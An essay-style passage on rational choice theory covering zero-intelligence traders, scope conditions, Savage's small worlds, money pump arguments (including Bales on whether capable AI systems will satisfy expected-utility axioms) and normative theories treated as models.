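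Economists measure the efficiency of such a market by the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders actually achieve. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the results were:

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Graduate students | Close to 99% |
| Random programs that refuse losses | Close to 99% |
| Random programs without this rule | Below 90% |

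Sunder was so surprised that he and Gode spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many bugs, but none that changed the results.

A simplified auction shows how random bids can do so well. Suppose a seller with no costs sells one unit to the higher of two bidders. The unit is worth 10 to one buyer and 2 to the other. If both bid at random between 0 and 10, each wins half the time, and the average gain is 6 out of a possible 10. If each instead bids at random between 0 and her own value, the second buyer wins only 10% of the time, and the average gain rises to 9.2. Raising the second buyer's value to 6 lets her win 30% of the time, but less is lost when she does, and the average gain is 8.8. At any value she might have, the average gain is at least 87.5% of the maximum. In a model with unlimited numbers of extra buyers and sellers whose trades, like the second buyer's,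 reduce the total gain, Sunder reports a minimum of about 80%.

So an efficient market is poor evidence that its traders maximise. Random traders also give economists a baseline for testing other claims. For instance, theory predicts that a price cap set above the market price will have no effect, but experiments with people find several. Researchers had attributed these to traders changing their strategies, but Ladley reports that random traders reproduced five of seven such effects. He also describes a model of random orders, with its main parameters estimated from London Stock Exchange data, that explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

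The random-trader baseline also holds only under certain conditions. Cliff and Bruten repeated the simulations in 1997 and found that random traders resemble people only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. In lopsided markets, they needed traders who adjusted their profit margins in response to others' bids. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* found that the original results depended crucially on a detail of the market's rules that nobody had noticed. The students' profits also moved slightly closer to the theoretical prediction from one trading day to the next, while the programs' did not, which suggests that memory or strategy has some effect.

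The market's share of the achievement is also debatable. Sunder regards the rule against losses as almost indistinguishable from the budget limits that markets impose anyway. But a market can't stop a buyer with enough cash from paying 8 for something that is worth 5 to her. To avoid the loss, she has to know what it is worth to her and refuse, which takes a little rationality, though far less than maximising.

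### Where the environment does the work

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational choice explanations need not describe anyone's psychology, and that they work best where the environment leaves people little room to choose. The theory does better with firms in competitive markets than with consumers, and better with parties in competitive elections than with voters. A firm that ignores profit goes out of business, so an economist can work out what it must do from its position in the market. Consumers who choose badly are not forced out of the market, so their behavior is harder to work out this way.

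As Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain, Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that firms survive by making a positive profit, which need not be the largest possible, and may do so by luck or imitation. How closely the survivors resemble profit maximisers therefore depends on how hard they have to compete. For example, if a product sells for 10, a firm that makes it for 8 and a firm that makes it for 9.5 both survive, but only the firm with the lower cost survives if new competitors push the price down to 9.

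Satz and Ferejohn give the abstraction-first theorist the scope condition she needs, one she can check before seeing how people behave, for example by counting a firm's competitors or looking at its margins. But the tighter the constraint, the less the agent model adds to a description of the constraint itself. If only one price lets a firm survive, "it chooses the most profitable price" and "firms with any other price have gone" lead to the same prediction. A researcher could tell them apart only by loosening the constraint, for example by granting a firm a monopoly, and seeing whether it raises its price to the most profitable level.

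The reliance on constraints also limits how far economists can extend the theory beyond markets. Becker himself applied economics well beyond them, but Econlib notes that his argument covers only constraints that directly change which options people have. A tax on sugar reduces what a shopper who chooses at random can buy, so she buys less on average, but a neighbour's disapproval leaves her options unchanged, and she buys as much as before. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), which deliberately reads Becker against his own intentions, takes the emphasis on constraints to suggest that different institutions would produce a different economics.

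### Adjusting the scope afterwards

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro accused rational choice theorists of deciding too late where their theory applies. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), they reviewed the theory's use in political science and argued that its practitioners had produced few new findings that survived testing. When evidence went against the theory, they said, its defenders tended to revise it to fit or declare the case outside its domain.

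Voting is the standard example. Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at \$10,000, has one chance in ten million of deciding the election, and would spend \$5 worth of time voting. Her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she should stay at home, and so should nearly everyone else. Yet millions of people vote. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed adding the satisfaction of doing one's duty to the benefits of voting. If nobody measures that satisfaction separately, any turnout will fit the theory, because those who voted must have felt enough of it and those who stayed at home too little. Another response is to say the theory applies only when the stakes are high.

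One reply from defenders was that every theory has a limited domain, so having limits doesn't discredit this one. That is true, but Green and Shapiro objected to limits that theorists choose in order to exclude their failures. "High stakes" is a proper scope condition if someone says beforehand how high the stakes must be and shows that the theory also works in other cases above that threshold. Satz and Ferejohn's condition is better in this respect because it comes with a reason to expect the theory to fail outside it.

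Defenders of the theory also replied that critics should offer something better before asking anyone to give it up. This reply has had less force for prediction since the work of Becker and that of Gode and Sunder, because random choice within a budget is a definite alternative that takes little computation.

The best reply concerns changes in turnout. Bernard Grofman argued in 1993 that the theory might fail to explain why so many people vote and still explain why fewer vote when voting becomes harder. If the satisfaction people get from doing their duty stays the same, raising the cost of voting from \$5 to \$8 should keep home those who value that satisfaction at between \$5 and \$8. Random choice does not predict this. Rain makes voting unpleasant but still possible, so citizens who decided by tossing a coin would turn out in equal numbers whatever the weather. Lower turnout on wet days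 would therefore be evidence that voters weigh costs, whereas a fall in sugar purchases after a tax is not evidence that shoppers do.

### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, limited its scope from the outset. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he set out axioms for preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose one plan for her whole life. Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap" and thought it absurd if carried to extremes, since nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He proposed applying the theory only to small worlds, which are simplified decision problems that leave out most distinctions between states.

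His best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which is either good or rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. One possible outcome is a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. In a larger world, a six-egg omelette would not be a final outcome, because how good it is depends on who comes to breakfast.

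A small world can mislead the person who uses it. The person with the boat, for example, may have got her figure of 200 for a year aboard a seaworthy boat by imagining a quiet mooring. If there is a 50% chance of noisy neighbours, and a year next to them is worth only 120, the figure should have been 160. The expected utility of the boat then falls from 110 to

$$0.5 \times 160 + 0.5 \times 20 = 90$$

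and she should stay at home, which is worth 100. If the 200 had already been an average over quiet and noisy moorings, adding the neighbours to the problem would have changed nothing.

Savage knew that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give a different answer from a more detailed one. He could not give general criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience. So although the scope condition rightly requires the small problem to give the same answer as the larger one, nobody can check this in full. James Joyce's test for simplified decision problems has the same problem.

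So the normative theory involves abstraction too. Even someone who is sure that expected utility is the right standard has to choose which small world to apply it to, and the standard doesn't determine that choice.

### The money pump

A popular argument for obeying axioms like Savage's is that a trader can take money from anyone who violates them. Suppose that someone prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny each time she swaps for something she prefers. She starts with an apple and pays to swap it for the banana, then the carrot, then the apple. She now has an apple again but three pennies less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

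*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines some researchers' use of this argument to predict that highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses, therefore satisfy the axioms, and therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility. The argument works only if there is a money pump for every axiom in the set.

| Axiom | What it requires | Is there a money pump? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C | Yes |
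| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B still prefers it when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead | Yes |
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Disputed |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | None known |

The dispute about completeness concerns options that someone can't compare. Suppose she has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and would still have none if the Paris job paid slightly less. She might swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for Paris at the lower salary. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Elliott Thornley has used this kind of reasoning to argue that no money pump supports completeness for AI systems. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds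 when the aim is only to model behaviour.

Continuity fails more clearly. Someone might refuse to take any risk of a terrible outcome, however small, for a modest gain. She would pay a penny to remove a risk of 10%, 1% or one in a billion. This may seem strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because she gets a lower risk for her penny. Bales imagines an AI system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. It could behave this way without being easy to swindle, since it would still hand over £100 only if that was the best use of the money.

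He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages.

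A money pump does no harm unless somebody knows about the flawed preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to offer. Exploiters more often use fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Removing the flaws also takes effort. If the fruit buyer needs an hour worth \$20 to sort out her preferences, doing so is worthwhile only if she expects at least 667 rounds with the trader. For a complicated set of preferences, making every choice consistent may be beyond any computer. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid losses may push AI systems towards expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, without making them maximisers.

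His last objection is that any behaviour, including the fruit buyer's, fits some utility function. She maximises expected utility if she values a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. So the money pump shows that she is irrational only if someone has already decided that the time of the trade shouldn't matter to her. That assumption is reasonable for fruit on a table, but it is a judgement about her objective and doesn't follow from the axioms.

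Even a complete set of money pumps would not settle the dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theorists. The axioms restrict how an agent ranks gambles, but they don't determine which gamble she faces if she takes one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Bales sets this dispute aside as largely independent of his question.

### Can a valid model give anyone a reason to act?

A model that predicts behaviour well can give people reasons to act in an ordinary, indirect way. If a model of drivers as hurrying home correctly predicts a jam at six, someone who wants to avoid the jam has a reason to leave at five. A dieter who learns that he eats whatever is on his desk has a reason to keep cookies in the cupboard. In both cases, the reason depends on the person's aim as well as the fact the model provides. The dieter can't derive his aim from the model, which would fit equally well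 if he were happy to go on eating.

Several philosophers have proposed treating normative theories as models. In *Idealisations in normative models* (2013), Mark Colyvan argues that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifications that theorists adopt for convenience, much as astronomers ignore the pull of distant bodies. On this view, a person with incomplete preferences need not be irrational. The completeness axiom may leave out a fact about her, and a theorist has to ask whether the omission matters to the question at hand.

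Michael Titelbaum takes a similar approach to rules for changing one's beliefs in *Quitting Certainties* (2012). He gives his formal framework a domain of applicability, a set of situations in which its verdicts about what is rational can be trusted, and tests it by comparing its verdicts with considered judgements about particular cases. Joe Roussos, in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that formal theories of rational belief do badly when read as collections of true claims and much better when read as models, which are useful even though parts of them are false. He accepts that, on this reading, a conclusion about what people should believe no longer follows directly from the formalism, because it may be a by-product of a simplification.

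This work brings the abstraction-first view much closer to giving advice than Wentworth did. It lets a theorist stipulate a notion of optimality, state its scope and test it against judgements about what people should do, which take the place of the low-level description. If maximizing expected utility is the right advice for decisions about insurance, medical tests and boats, a person with a similar problem has some reason to follow it, just as she has reason to trust a map that has been right about nearby streets.

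Testing a model requires something to compare it with, and where the rival notions of optimality disagree, people's judgements tend to disagree too. MacAskill thinks it is obvious that nobody should take the box with a visible bomb in it, and Demski doesn't. A modeller could honestly put such cases outside the model's domain and give no advice about them, and most people would lose little. But this doesn't help an engineer whose program will run on a thousand machines and play against its own copies, because those are the cases she has to decide.

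A failed test also means something different for a normative model. An astronomer changes her model when it conflicts with her telescope observations, but when a normative model conflicts with somebody's judgement, the judgement may be the thing to change. A person who is shown that she has paid three pennies to get her own apple back may well decide that her preferences were confused. An abstraction-first theorist can allow for this by adjusting the model and the judgements in light of each other, but she then has to weigh one against the other, and she can't do that by counting correct predictions.

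### Axioms, units and advice

An optimality-first theorist would keep only the axioms she could defend as requirements on choice, however well the others fitted people's behaviour. On the evidence Bales collects, continuity is the hardest axiom to defend. She would also need a further principle to specify what would happen under each option, since the usual axioms don't. An abstraction-first theorist would keep continuity as a simplification wherever it did no harm, an approach Bales thinks worth taking seriously. But she would also want to know whether each axiom helps to predict anything that a model of random choice within a budget doesn't.

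Under the abstraction-first approach, the unit of analysis should depend on the question. The average shopper is a good enough unit for predicting sales but a bad one for measuring how much people benefit from their purchases. A double auction gets close to the largest possible gain from trade, so one could treat the whole market as the agent when studying efficiency, even when no trader in it is maximising. Countries can look like single agents under some voting rules but not others. The optimality-first theorist will ask whose objective the unit is supposed to serve. Alice, Bob and Carol's board would have consistent preferences if Alice made every decision, but that consistency gives Bob and Carol no reason to agree to the arrangement.

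An optimality-first theorist would want economists to defend expected utility as a standard before using it to give advice. An abstraction-first theorist would want them to say which small world they used, what they left out of it, and in which similar problems the same method has given advice that people still endorsed afterwards. The person with the boat could use both, because she needs someone to tell her why 110 should beat 100 and someone to ask about the neighbours.
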